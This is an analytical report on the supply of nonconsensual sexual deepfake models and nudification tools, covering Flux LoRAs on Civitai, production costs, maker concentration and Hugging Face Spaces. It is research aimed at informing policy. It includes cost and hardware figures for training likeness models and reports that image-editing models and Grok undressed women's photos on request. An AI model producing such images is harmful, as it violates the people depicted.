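Hawkins and colleagues link the jump in "Celebrity" uploads to Flux, which they say improved the quality of open models and made them cheaper to customise. As evidence, they cite the smaller sample that they sorted by base model, in which 35% of Flux LoRAs on Civitai (1,085 of 3,072) depicted an identifiable person, compared with 11% of Stable Diffusion LoRAs (799 of 7,119).

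The Flux models had collected 721,705 downloads in under five months. The Stable Diffusion likeness models in the sample had 759,049, although some had been on the site for two years. The share of Flux LoRAs that were likeness models was rising and stood at 44.3% in December 2024.

The jump and the shares come from different data and have different weaknesses. Hawkins and colleagues measured the jump using only the "Celebrity" tag. They applied no download cutoff and did not look for a base model in the name, so neither filter could have caused the jump, though something else that happened in August 2024 might have.

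General growth of the site could explain the size of the increase. Users posted 2.8 times as many images in December 2024 as in an average month between January and July, while uploads of likeness models, on the estimates above, rose by a factor of 2 to 2.7. But image postings grew by only 13% in August, less than in any of the previous five months. Gradual growth would not produce a sudden jump in one kind of upload, so the timing is the best evidence that Flux mattered.

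At some point between 17 and 22 August 2024, Civitai also banned paid requests for models of real people, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. Some people who could no longer commission a likeness model may have trained and uploaded one themselves, but there were too few of them to explain much of the jump. The 323 requests for real people average about 21 a month, while the jump added at least 800 models a month.

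Efficient fine-tuning is a weaker explanation for the rise than Hawkins and colleagues suggest. They call it the main driver and point out that 80% of the "Celebrity" models are LoRAs, which are small add-on files. But Wei and colleagues found that LoRAs and a close variant already made up 84% of all Civitai models in December 2023, eight months before Flux was released. So if Flux caused the jump, better pictures are a more likely reason than the arrival of LoRAs.

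The size of Flux's contribution is uncertain. On the estimates above, people uploaded between 4,100 and 7,500 more likeness models from August to December 2024 than they would have at the earlier pace. The 1,085 Flux models in the sample equal between a seventh and a quarter of those extra uploads. The rest may be Flux models that never reached 250 downloads or whose names don't mention Flux, or new models for Stable Diffusion. No published count separates these cases.

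#### How much of the 35% comes from the sampling?

The difference between 35% for Flux and 11% for Stable Diffusion depends heavily on which uploaders put the base model's name in the title. Uploaders had little reason to name it when almost everything on Civitai ran on some version of Stable Diffusion. Flux LoRAs were the exception, so naming Flux in the title helped people find the right file. The sample therefore probably caught a much larger fraction of the Flux likeness models than of the Stable Diffusion ones.

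That alone would not distort the shares if makers of likeness models and makers of other models labelled their work equally often, but the site's own records suggest that they did not. In December 2023, before Flux existed, 15.5% of all Civitai models carried the real-person mark, compared with 11% in the Stable Diffusion sample. The Flux share is about 2.3 times the site-wide figure, compared with 3.2 times the sample figure.

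The 250-download cutoff could have produced the rising trend, because a LoRA uploaded in August had four or five months to reach it, while one uploaded in December had a few weeks. For example, if 30 of every 100 new Flux LoRAs are likeness models in every month, and 80% of both kinds pass the cutoff given enough time, the measured share for August is correct at 30%. But if likeness models become popular faster, 15 of December's 30 might pass in time, compared with only 19 of the other 70. The measured share for December would then be 44%, even though likeness models were still 30% of uploads.

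Nobody has published how fast the two kinds collect downloads, so this remains possible. Total downloads are weak evidence for the opposite. The Flux likeness models in the sample averaged about 670 downloads each, compared with about 1,370 for the other Flux LoRAs. If likeness models generally draw fewer downloads, the cutoff removes more of them, and the true share is higher than 35%. But a few very popular models can dominate an average, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a typical model reaches 250 downloads.

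Hugging Face provides a partial check, because the cutoff there was 10 downloads a month and did not depend on a model's age in the same way. Hawkins and colleagues classed 186 of 1,286 Flux derivatives there (14.5%) as likeness models, against 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) for Stable Diffusion, a much wider gap than on Civitai. A cutoff based on recent downloads does favour new models, so older likeness models may have dropped out. Some of the 186 may also be copies of models on Civitai. Even so, only a very strong bias could create a difference that large, so the higher share for Flux seems to be real.

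Later evidence also shows that Flux is widely used for abuse. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found 4,216 working links to models shared in 4chan's AI nudification communities. Flux was the base for 29.5% of the fine-tuned models, second to SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with 35.9%. These figures don't show when the models were uploaded, so they can't confirm that Flux caused the jump.

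The 44.3% for December is the least reliable of the Flux figures because it depends most on the cutoff. A safer estimate is the five-month likeness share of about a third, roughly twice the usual share on Civitai.

Some of the new Flux models may depict people who were already the subject of a Stable Diffusion model. LoRAs made for one family of base models don't work with another, so each popular release gives uploaders a reason to make new models of the same people. None of the studies counts how many people were first depicted in a Flux model, and that number could be much smaller than the number of new files.

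## What does it cost to make or use one?

An uploader who has made one likeness model can make another for the next base model for almost nothing. Nearly all the money goes into training the base model, which the developer pays for. Everyone else needs at most some photographs and a few minutes on a graphics card. Since 2025, one photograph has often been enough.

### What the developer pays

The information sheet published with the first Stable Diffusion weights lists 150,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, put the cost at about $600,000 at market prices, or $4 an hour. Salaries and abandoned experiments would add to that.

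Once the weights are public, nobody else has to pay to train the model again. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that, according to the analysis firm Graphika, app developers were getting open-source models for free, and these made far better pictures than the tools of a few years earlier. Without these models, a nudification business would have to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars training a generator of that quality before its first sale.

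### Twenty photographs and fifteen minutes

Hawkins and colleagues estimate that making a likeness model takes at least about 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. They didn't train any models themselves. The number of images comes from uploaders' descriptions of their own models and from a Civitai guide that suggests 20 to 30 for Flux. The memory and time come from a 2024 YouTube tutorial.

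The three minimums may not be achievable together. Some of the most popular likeness models used around 200 images, and tutorial writers have good reason to advertise their quickest run. The figures show roughly the least a maker needs, but not how good the result is.

The photographs are usually free. Wang and colleagues found that makers of misuse derivatives collected them from the social media accounts of identifiable people. Twenty pictures is not many for someone who posts regularly. Hawkins and colleagues found one likeness model on Civitai that depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

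Amazon has rented out machines with one 24-gigabyte graphics card at a standard rate of about $1 an hour, and smaller companies have charged less. At $1 an hour, a 15-minute run costs 25 cents and ten attempts cost $2.50. Mostaque's $600,000 is about 2.4 million times the cost of a single run.

Hawkins and colleagues say anyone with an ordinary laptop and an internet connection can carry out the process. That is fair if the laptop's owner rents a graphics card, since few laptops have the required 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

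#### Was it more expensive in 2022?

The website Civitai already held about 87,000 models in December 2023. That count doesn't support the claim by Hawkins and colleagues that few open models were widely fine-tuned before 2024 because the work was expensive and hard to control.

By a rough calculation, the hardware needed in 2022 was also much the same. Software that trains a whole network usually keeps four numbers in memory for every weight: the weight itself, its latest correction and two running averages of earlier corrections. At four bytes per number, Stable Diffusion's 859 million weights need about 14 gigabytes, plus the memory used to process the pictures. Shops already sold home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes in 2022.

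Flux.1 has about 12 billion weights. Training all of them, with four numbers stored for each weight, would take roughly 190 gigabytes of memory, far more than any home graphics card holds. A LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, so the software stores four numbers only for each weight in the add-on. It stores one number for each original weight and can round it to one or two bytes, which reduces the total to about 12 to 24 gigabytes, plus working space.

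| | Full copy of Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Flux LoRA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the subject | 3 to 5 | 20 to 30 |
| Weights in the base model | 859 million | About 12 billion |
| Training memory for the weights | About 14 GB | 12 to 24 GB |
| Typical size of the new file | 3.4 GB | Megabytes to a few hundred megabytes |

The numbers of pictures aren't quite comparable, because the 2022 figure comes from DreamBooth's tests on objects and pets, while people who make likeness models want a face that others will recognise.

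The cost of making a likeness model probably didn't fall much between 2022 and 2024. For about the same money, a maker got a much better base model and a file small enough to share easily. Better tutorials and simpler programs also saved beginners time.

Newcomers still need to learn, and other people often help them for free. The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* covers 282,154 posts on 4chan and 78,308 on Reddit from June to November 2025. The researchers use the term "educators" for users who shared tutorials, recommended files and answered follow-up questions, and found that 56.3% of them had helped less experienced users become more advanced. Technically skilled people gathered on 4chan, while people who only wanted pictures were more active on Reddit.

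#### 446,000 a year or 868,069 a month?

Civitai also trains LoRAs for its users on rented machines, so they don't need their own graphics card. The company reported 446,000 of these LoRAs for 2024, or about 37,000 a month. A case study from one of its computing suppliers gives 868,069 a month, more than 23 times as many.

Growth after 2024 could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The site gained about 11,000 models of all kinds a month during 2024. If users published only one in twenty of 868,069 newly trained LoRAs, the site would gain 43,000 models a month from those alone.

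The two totals more likely measure different things. A training run typically saves several versions of the LoRA so the user can pick the best. If the supplier counted saved files and each run produced ten, 868,069 files would come from about 87,000 runs, a little over twice the monthly average for 2024. The supplier may also have counted failed or repeated jobs.

This explanation is a guess, but the company's figure is safer to use for 2024. Neither figure shows how many of the LoRAs depicted real people.

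### Most makers worked for almost nothing

Civitai lets users tip makers in Buzz, a site currency that sells at 5,000 for $5. The 34,439 likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had received almost 1.5 million Buzz, or about $1,500. That averages roughly 4 cents per model, 53 cents for each of the 2,804 people who had uploaded one, and a hundredth of a cent for each of the 14.9 million downloads.

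Most of these people can't have been doing it for the tips. Some may have earned money in other ways, since users could post paid requests on Civitai, and Wang and colleagues found makers using their model pages to advertise premium versions of models, finished sets of pictures and custom training that they sold elsewhere. One operation had 668 misuse derivatives on three sites and a commission service with 914 completed orders.

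Some of the 914 orders may not be for likeness models, but they show that some people pay for a job that costs the maker perhaps a few dollars in computing. Customers are paying mostly for the maker's skill and time.

The low tips also matter for policy. Cutting off payments would reduce the supply if makers depended on income from the site, but people who upload for nothing would carry on.

### What customers pay

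Most people who want a fake nude of someone they know upload a photograph to a website and don't handle a LoRA themselves. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), a study of how well current AI rules protect adult victims, counts nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people without technical skill make such pictures within minutes.

An article from USENIX, a computing-research association, lists prices starting at 6 cents a picture, though the first picture may cost more on a site that sells credits in bundles. Some sites ask customers only to watch advertisements, and some deliver in as little as 15 seconds.

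*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) examined 20 popular nudification websites. Most explicitly targeted pictures of women. Some advertised only the removal of clothes, while others also offered to place the person in sexual positions. Payment methods ranged from credit cards to cryptocurrency.

Even 6 cents is far more than the computing for a picture costs. If a picture takes ten seconds on a card that rents for $1 an hour, the computing costs about 0.3 cents, a twentieth of the price. On a home card that draws 400 watts, the electricity costs about 0.03 cents. The operator also has to pay for the website, advertising, payment fees and failed pictures, but advertisements can cover the cost of computing. A further fall in that cost would therefore make little difference to the customer.

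### One photograph and a plain request

Makers have to train a separate likeness model for each person, but an image-editing model works from a photograph of the person and a written instruction. Developers began publishing strong image-editing models, such as Black Forest Labs' Flux.1 Kontext, in 2025.

To build one, the developer trains a network on examples that each contain a source picture, an instruction and the desired result. When someone uses it, the software compresses the photograph into a small grid of numbers and gives it to the network alongside the noise. The attention layers can use the photograph at every step, so the face, pose and background carry over to the new picture. The weights stay the same whoever is in the photograph.

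Ordinary users already had easy access before the newer open models. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the change for them to 2023, when an internet connection and a single photograph became enough to target any woman. Apps at that time did the technical work for the user. Since 2025, a general-purpose open model can follow the request directly, so app operators have less to build, and someone with a downloaded copy may not need an operator at all.

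Closed tools can cause the same harm. In May 2025, *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported that people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to remove the clothes from photos that women had posted. Qiwei (2026) cites a January 2026 finding by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, that undressing people in images had become the most common use of Grok.

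X could still change Grok for everyone after release, unlike a developer of open weights. According to the online-safety charity SWGfL, X said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing and had limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers.

### AI Forensics' test of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts 1.5 million Spaces, which are small demonstration apps that run in a web browser. Many are free, and the user installs nothing. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026) presents AI Forensics' investigation of Spaces. The investigation has three separate parts, which news coverage has tended to treat as one.

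The researchers tested the nine models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest for image editing on 25 June 2026. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked it once, in plain words, to undress her, without trying to trick it. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

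The test was small, with only nine models and one request, but a high success rate without any trickery is good evidence that the ability is common. The result doesn't show that developers released the models in that state, because a Space can run a derivative as easily as an original.

The often-quoted 3% comes from an audit in which researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the finished pictures, and none checked the user's request or uploaded photograph. A letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) gives the number of audited Spaces as nearly 500, so about 15 had any check. The audit could miss a filter that runs outside the Space, such as on the server of another company that supplies the model.

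To learn what people ask for, the researchers also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. These recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. Another AI model sorted them, and the researchers checked part of the sorting by hand.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
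| All submissions | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the photograph | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they hadn't labelled their Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high for image-editing Spaces in general. People can make ordinary edits with Gemini or ChatGPT, but those whose requests these services refuse have to look elsewhere and may try any new Space they find. Some users who got an error probably reworded their request and tried again. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the people in the photographs were real. Still, demand is clearly large, and it reached Spaces that nobody had advertised.

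According to WIRED reporting cited in the Joint Economic Committee's letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. The same reporting says the company called filtering requests or scanning pictures across the whole platform technically impossible. The letter, signed by Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, asked the company what it had tried and what had prevented it.

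In August, Bouchaud and Faddoul of AI Forensics reported in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (2026) that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces ran on the same software framework, which lets other programs send them requests automatically. They built a system that submits a test picture to a Space, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face is still the same. It found several Spaces that would undress the person in the picture.

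Hugging Face's technical objection to filtering is a weak reason for leaving such Spaces online, because a site can remove a tool that fails an outside test without monitoring anyone's requests. The objection still has some merit, since testing each Space from outside is different from monitoring every request, and a Space could pass the test and be altered the next day.

### Abuse without a derivative

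Counts of derivative models leave out cases where someone undresses a photograph with an unaltered editing model, because no new model appears on a hosting site. The roughly 655 requests in AI Forensics' experiment would have added nothing to such a count, even if every one had produced a picture. Wang and colleagues also excluded models designed only for turning one image into another, so their 23,947 misuse derivatives don't include specialised editing models.

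The victims missing from counts of likeness models also differ from those who are counted. Of the 100 most downloaded likeness models on Civitai, 71 depicted women who work in film, television or music. In AI Forensics' experiment, recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests. Counts of likeness models mostly cover famous people because uploaders want subjects that strangers will search for. Someone who targets a classmate or colleague has no reason to publish a model, and now has little reason to train one.

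A fall in the number of likeness models after 2025 could therefore mean either that abuse fell or that people switched to editing. The usual measure of lag, the time from a model's release to its first misuse derivatives, also misses the misuse of editing models. Those derivatives took at least six weeks to appear for Stable Diffusion, but an editing model that accepts a plain request can be misused on the day its developer publishes it. To compare editing models with earlier releases, researchers would have to test the models and hosted tools directly, much as Bouchaud and Faddoul's system does, and record how many comply with misuse requests.

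## How concentrated is the supply?

Making a likeness model takes as little as 15 minutes and about 25 cents' worth of computing, so thousands of people could each make one. On Civitai, thousands of people, half of the uploaders, did make just one each, but the other half made almost all the models. Downloads, base models and hosting sites are also unevenly distributed. This matters because a site or a regulator can deal with twenty accounts or two websites much more easily than with thousands of strangers.

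### A market of five people

The simplest measure of concentration is a top share, the part of the total that comes from the largest few contributors. If five people upload 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1 models, the top 20% of uploaders (one person) accounts for 12 of the 20 models, or 60%.

A Lorenz curve shows every top share at once. To draw one, list the people from most to least active and keep a running total:

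| Uploaders counted so far | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the models | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

The curve plots the second row against the first. If each person had made four models, it would be a straight diagonal. The further it bulges from the diagonal, the more concentrated the supply. Economists often start with the least active person instead, which puts the same bulge below the diagonal.

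The Gini coefficient reduces the curve to one number, twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. The same number comes from comparing every person with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of models person i made and n is the number of people. In the example, the differences within the ten possible pairs add up to 50. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 100, and divides by 2 × 5 × 20 = 200, so G is 0.5. G is 0 when everyone made the same number of models. If one person had made all 20, G would be 0.8, the maximum for five people. This maximum approaches 1 as the number of people grows.

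The Gini coefficient ignores how many participants there are. If two websites each hold half of all models, the coefficient is 0, yet closing both would remove every model. For anyone who wants to reduce the supply, a more useful number is how many of the largest participants it takes to reach half the total, which is one in this example.

### Half the makers, 96% of the models

Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 likeness models on Civitai, an average of 12 each. About half of the accounts (1,397) uploaded only one model. The other 1,407 uploaded the remaining 33,042 models, or about 96%, and one of these accounts uploaded 975.

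Hawkins and colleagues describe a core group of very active makers and suggest that banning them could slow the supply. The size of that group depends on how the 33,042 models were divided among the 1,407 accounts, which they did not publish. But the figures they did publish set limits. If no account made more than 975, the division must lie somewhere between these two extremes:

| | Most even division | Most uneven division |
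|---|---|---|
| Who made the 33,042 models | One account made 975 and 1,406 made about 23 each | 31 accounts made 975 each and nearly all the rest made two |
| Gini coefficient, all 2,804 accounts | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Accounts behind half of all the models | About 710 | 18 |

Neither extreme is realistic, but the range is wide enough to change the policy. One moderator could review 18 accounts in a day, but reviewing 710 would take a standing team, and many of those accounts would belong to people who had made only about two dozen models.

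It is risky to narrow the range by assuming a power law, a pattern in which the number of accounts with at least x models falls by the same factor each time x doubles. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) tested for a power law in the use of 874 LoRAs at a commercial image service. The full set did not fit, and only the 154 most-used LoRAs were compatible with a power law.

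The largest account made 975 models, 2.8% of the total, so banning it alone would barely have changed the supply. It averaged more than one model a day over the 26 months, but at 25 cents a run the computing would have cost only about $250. Supply may be more concentrated among people than among accounts, because one person can run several accounts.

The wider set of misuse derivatives looks less concentrated. Wang and colleagues traced their 23,947 entries to 7,372 developers, an average of just over three each. Fourteen developers had more than 100 each, so together they made at least 6% of the entries. Some of the difference probably comes from the keyword search, which may find only five of a developer's 50 models. Counting each version separately makes the supply look more concentrated, since a developer who updates one model ten times appears with ten or more entries. The true concentration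 could therefore be higher or lower.

Language models with their safety training removed have a similar long tail of producers. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that 61% of producers published a single model and 22 producers made 31% of the originals.

### The suppliers who use a name

Some suppliers post finished pictures instead of models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* covers 24,105 sexual images and videos collected from one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Sixty-one named accounts each posted at least five of these items, and together they posted 4,981, or 21% of the total. The ten busiest accounts posted 65% of those 4,981 items, and the leading account posted 780, about 19 a day.

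*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the University of Florida's account of 4chan and Reddit, found almost the same imbalance on another 4chan board. Ten accounts wrote 66% of the posts by named users. But named users wrote only 4% of the 282,154 posts, so the ten accounts wrote less than 3% of the total.

4chan users are anonymous unless they choose a name, so both figures of about two thirds describe a small visible group. The anonymous posts could come from a few busy people or from thousands of occasional ones. The people behind the 61 accounts may also post without a name, so their share is at least 21%.

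Advertising for paid nudification apps is less concentrated because customers recruit one another. Medeiros and colleagues found 1,021 Reddit users who had posted referral links, which usually earn the poster free credits when someone signs up. They posted such links an average of 2.4 times each, and each of the ten busiest was active on fewer than 15 of the 165 days.

### Downloads

The 100 most downloaded likeness models on Civitai were 0.3% of all 34,439 and had 9.6% of the downloads (1,432,393 of 14,908,183). They averaged about 14,300 downloads each, compared with about 390 for the rest. But if the site had deleted all 100, models accounting for 90% of past downloads would still have been available.

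Downloads are more concentrated than this among open models in general. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the full download history of Hugging Face for 851,000 models of every kind. From 2020 to 2025, 2,875 models ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These were about 0.3% of the models but received 49.6% of the downloads, five times the share of the top likeness models. The comparison is loose because software that automatically downloads the same few old models inflates the Hugging Face figures.

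LoRAs are a fairer comparison. At the commercial image service, the five most used of the 874 LoRAs (0.6%) accounted for 19.7% of use, and the Gini coefficient was 0.749. On Civitai, the second 100 likeness models, ranked by downloads, cannot have had more downloads than the first 100, so the top 200 (also 0.6%) had at most 19.2% of downloads. Although downloads and use are different measures, likeness models seem to be no more concentrated at the top than ordinary LoRAs.

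One reason is that a likeness model is useful only to people interested in the person it depicts, while a model that produces sexual images in general can serve everyone who wants them. The most downloaded misuse derivative that Wang and colleagues found is of this general kind and has 19 million downloads. Eleven others have more than a million each, so the twelve together have at least 30 million downloads, about a seventh of the roughly 210 million recorded for the whole collection.

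That last share is very rough, because about nine tenths of the recorded downloads appear in one archive site's entries, and it is unclear how the site calculates its totals. The general pattern is still plausible. Anyone wanting to reduce the use of general sexual models could start with a dozen files, but there is no comparable short list for likeness models.

### Three base families and two sites

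Of Wang and colleagues' misuse derivatives, 22,135 name the base model they were made for. The base models fall into 16 families, and three of them account for 79% of the derivatives:

| Base family | Misuse derivatives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrious | 7,917 | 36% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x | 4,812 | 22% |
| Pony | 4,779 | 22% |
| Flux.1 | 1,844 | 8% |
| SDXL | 1,341 | 6% |
| Eleven others | 1,442 | 7% |

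Illustrious and Pony are altered versions of SDXL that makers now treat as base models. If these two and a smaller offshoot are counted as SDXL, it underlies 64% of the misuse derivatives that a keyword search can find, and all versions of Stable Diffusion together underlie 86%.

These proportions describe a collection made up mostly of sexual and cartoon material. Flux has a much larger share of the models posted on 4chan's nudification board, at 29.5%, but the two leading families account for about two thirds of those models too.

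Hosting is even more concentrated. Civitai holds 10,678 of the 23,947 misuse derivatives and one archive site lists 8,318, together 79%. The archive site has only copies and links, so the two are not independent sources. 5,728 of its entries list Civitai as a source, and two smaller sites list Civitai as the source of another 1,046. Civitai therefore hosts, or is a listed source for, about 73% of the collection.

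The archive site keeps some of its copies on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues followed the links from 2,099 of its entries and found 3,820 model files in 942 repositories (shared folders). Only 424 accounts uploaded them. A third of the repositories held more than 100 files each, and two held the same 9,982 files. In four fifths of the repositories, the description was missing or empty, although Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report harmful uploads.

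If Hugging Face acted against those 424 accounts, it could affect about a quarter of the archive site's entries. The other entries rely on files stored elsewhere, and some of the 2,099 entries have more than one source.

Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that use misuse derivatives, but together these projects use only 216 of the derivatives. One company offers all but two of the 3,930 derivatives available through the two online services the researchers examined.

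All these shares cover only public sites that researchers can search. On the 4chan board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 4,014 posts mentioned general file-sharing services and 1,730 mentioned model-hosting sites. Users there also shared models by torrent, which sends files directly between users' computers. Hosting as a whole is therefore less concentrated than the 79% share implies, though nobody knows by how much.

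### Who pays for requests

Customers on Civitai could post paid requests, offering a reward in the site's currency that makers competed for. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* covers all 4,847 requests that were public when Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer collected them. They saved each page twice because the site showed its explicitness ratings only when it blurred the pictures.

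By their count, 48% of requests were NSFW. They used GPT-4.1, a language model, to pick out requests that seemed to involve real people. It examined both text and pictures when a request had no adult-rated picture, but only the title and description otherwise, because such models refuse to process very explicit pictures. One of the researchers then checked the results by hand, which left 323 requests. Using one person reduced exposure to disturbing material, but nobody else checked the judgements.

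Eighty-four percent of requests ended in an award. Awards averaged $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for others. Recorded payments total about $27,300, which is a lower bound because comments under some requests suggest that customers also paid makers privately.

The researchers calculated concentration separately for each kind of request:

| Kind of request | Share posted by the top 20% of requesters | Gini coefficient |
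|---|---|---|
| Real person, sexual or not | 56% | 0.45 |
| Not NSFW | 53% | 0.41 |
| NSFW | 49% | 0.37 |

Requests are less concentrated than the paper's introduction suggests when it refers to a small group of users driving most deepfake-related activity. A fifth of requesters posted 56% of requests, which is close to the five-person example, in which one person made 60%. The differences between the three rows are small, the categories overlap, and the paper gives no margins of error for the Gini coefficients. With only 323 requests for real people, a few very active requesters could account for the gap between 0.45 and 0.41.

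Supply was more concentrated than demand. The published figures imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.47 for makers of likeness models, higher than for any group of requesters, and the true figure is probably well above that. This is to be expected, because someone who has learned to train one model can train another for almost nothing, while each request costs the customer money.

Civitai could intervene in individual requests. On some pages it displayed a notice that a real person's likeness could be used only for work-safe, non-commercial pictures, and that the person could ask for the request to be removed. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for real people, but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones. Concentration among customers doesn't explain this difference, since the site had only 24 sexual requests to find.

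### The 668-model operation

Wang and colleagues also looked for groups of misuse derivatives with the same business behind them. They built a network connecting each model to its developer's account and to any outside links in its description, such as a payment page or chat contact. They clustered models that shared a link or referred to one another. After they discarded clusters held together only by a shared account, 398 clusters remained, containing 5,090 models, or 21% of the collection.

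Two people checked 100 of the clusters by hand and found that 96% were genuine groups. The method would miss an operator who uses a different contact for each model, and this check doesn't show how many groups were missed. The paper calls each cluster a "campaign", which is generous for the smallest ones, since they may be two models with the same tip page.

The largest cluster is the commission service, with 668 models. Two shared documents connect nearly all of them: a form listing 649 characters and art styles that customers could commission, with prices, and a spreadsheet of the 914 completed orders. Most of the models are for pornography and commercial characters, so the cluster is weak evidence about the trade in likenesses of real people.

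The cluster covers three sites, one of which is the archive site. The operators may not have uploaded anything there themselves, because copied descriptions keep their original links, so some of the 668 entries may be duplicates. Even with any duplicates included, the operation accounts for 2.8% of all misuse derivatives, the same share as the busiest account has among likeness models.

A second cluster, of 40 models, advertises a service that creates social media accounts in bulk, attracts followers and earns money from the traffic. The models are for pornography and deepfakes, and appear to serve mainly as advertisements.

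Wang and colleagues found 1,393 outside links in the descriptions of 5,405 models, including models that belonged to no cluster. Of these links, 43% led to platforms that sell memberships or digital goods. A few payment and membership companies may therefore be able to disrupt much of the commercial trade. These companies have little influence over likeness models on Civitai, which earned only about 4 cents per model in tips.

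### Chokepoints and replacements

A large share of the supply is not the same as the reduction that would follow from removing it. If a site bans the accounts behind a fraction s of new uploads, and other people replace a fraction r of what is lost, uploads fall by

s × (1 − r)

For example, if the banned accounts made half of all new likeness models and other people replaced 60% of those, uploads would fall by 20%. None of the studies measures this replacement rate, r, and there are reasons to expect it to be high and reasons to expect it to be low.

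The low cost of production suggests that suppliers who are removed would be easily replaced. Nearly 1,400 people on Civitai had made a likeness model and could make another, and a banned maker can open a new account. Experienced suppliers also teach new ones. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 17 of the 61 named suppliers gave practical advice on hardware or training.

But the same study also has evidence for a low value. Its researchers matched only 22.6% of requests to a reply showing the same face. The true figure is probably higher because their face-matching software misses some replies, but fewer requests would go unanswered if spare suppliers were waiting for work. The leading supplier also seems to have created some of the demand, because requests rose sharply whenever that account opened a new thread. Removing such a person could reduce both requests and pictures, at least until someone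 else built up a similar following.

Supply is probably easier to replace for models than for custom pictures. A supplier has to spend time on each custom picture, while one model of a famous person can serve everyone who wants it, and a saved copy works as well as the original. Banning a prolific uploader therefore mainly stops new models and does little about existing ones unless the site deletes them and other sites refuse the copies. Medeiros and colleagues list hosting sites, file-sharing services and payment companies among the possible chokepoints and conclude that acting on any one alone is unlikely to be enough.

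The 1,397 uploaders with a single model each account for only 4% of models, but they could have depicted up to 1,397 different people, and one model is enough to harm the person it depicts. Removing the busiest accounts would cut the number of models much faster than the number of people who had a reason to make one.

Misuse is hardest to limit through base models. Three families are the basis for most misuse derivatives, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites could refuse new derivatives of a particular family, but this would also block the ordinary ones. A developer has the most control before release, when it can still decide what the model learns and whether to publish the weights.

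## Why do some releases attract more misuse than others?

Developers choose a model's training data before release, and Stability AI chose differently for successive versions of Stable Diffusion. It trained version 1 on lightly filtered web images and removed adult pictures from the data for version 2. It has described the training data for the next model, SDXL, only in general terms. Users published tens of thousands of NSFW derivatives of version 1 and of SDXL, but fewer than 200 of version 2. The filter explains part of that difference, but most of it arose because users abandoned version 2 for every kind of image, including landscapes.

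### What Stability AI removed

Version 1 was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of several billion web images and their captions. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found many hundreds of known CSAM images in that collection.

Removing the illegal images would not have solved the problem, because a model trained on explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. A Partnership on AI case study (2024) on the child-safety organisation Thorn gives both facts as reasons why Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a "uniquely high risk". Stability AI's Emad Mostaque made the same argument in remarks reported by The Decoder: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW." The company removed the NSFW images for version 2.0, in November 2022.

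Stability AI filtered the training images for Stable Diffusion 2 with a detector that scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. The developer chooses a cut-off and drops every image that scores above it. The model card that Microsoft Azure hosts for version 2.1 lists a cut-off of 0.1 and labels it "conservative". At that setting the filter drops even images that the detector rates as probably harmless, so it removes more pornography than a looser filter would, along with many innocent pictures of people.

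### 37,075 against 186

Kamachee and colleagues counted search results on Civitai to see what users did with each version. They recorded how many derivatives of each version were tagged NSFW and, for comparison, how many were "safe for work" (SFW). The last two rows below are calculated from their figures.

| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
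| NSFW-tagged derivatives | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of NSFW to SFW derivatives | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| SFW derivatives | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 27,600 |
| NSFW share of all derivatives | 33% | 17% | 41% |

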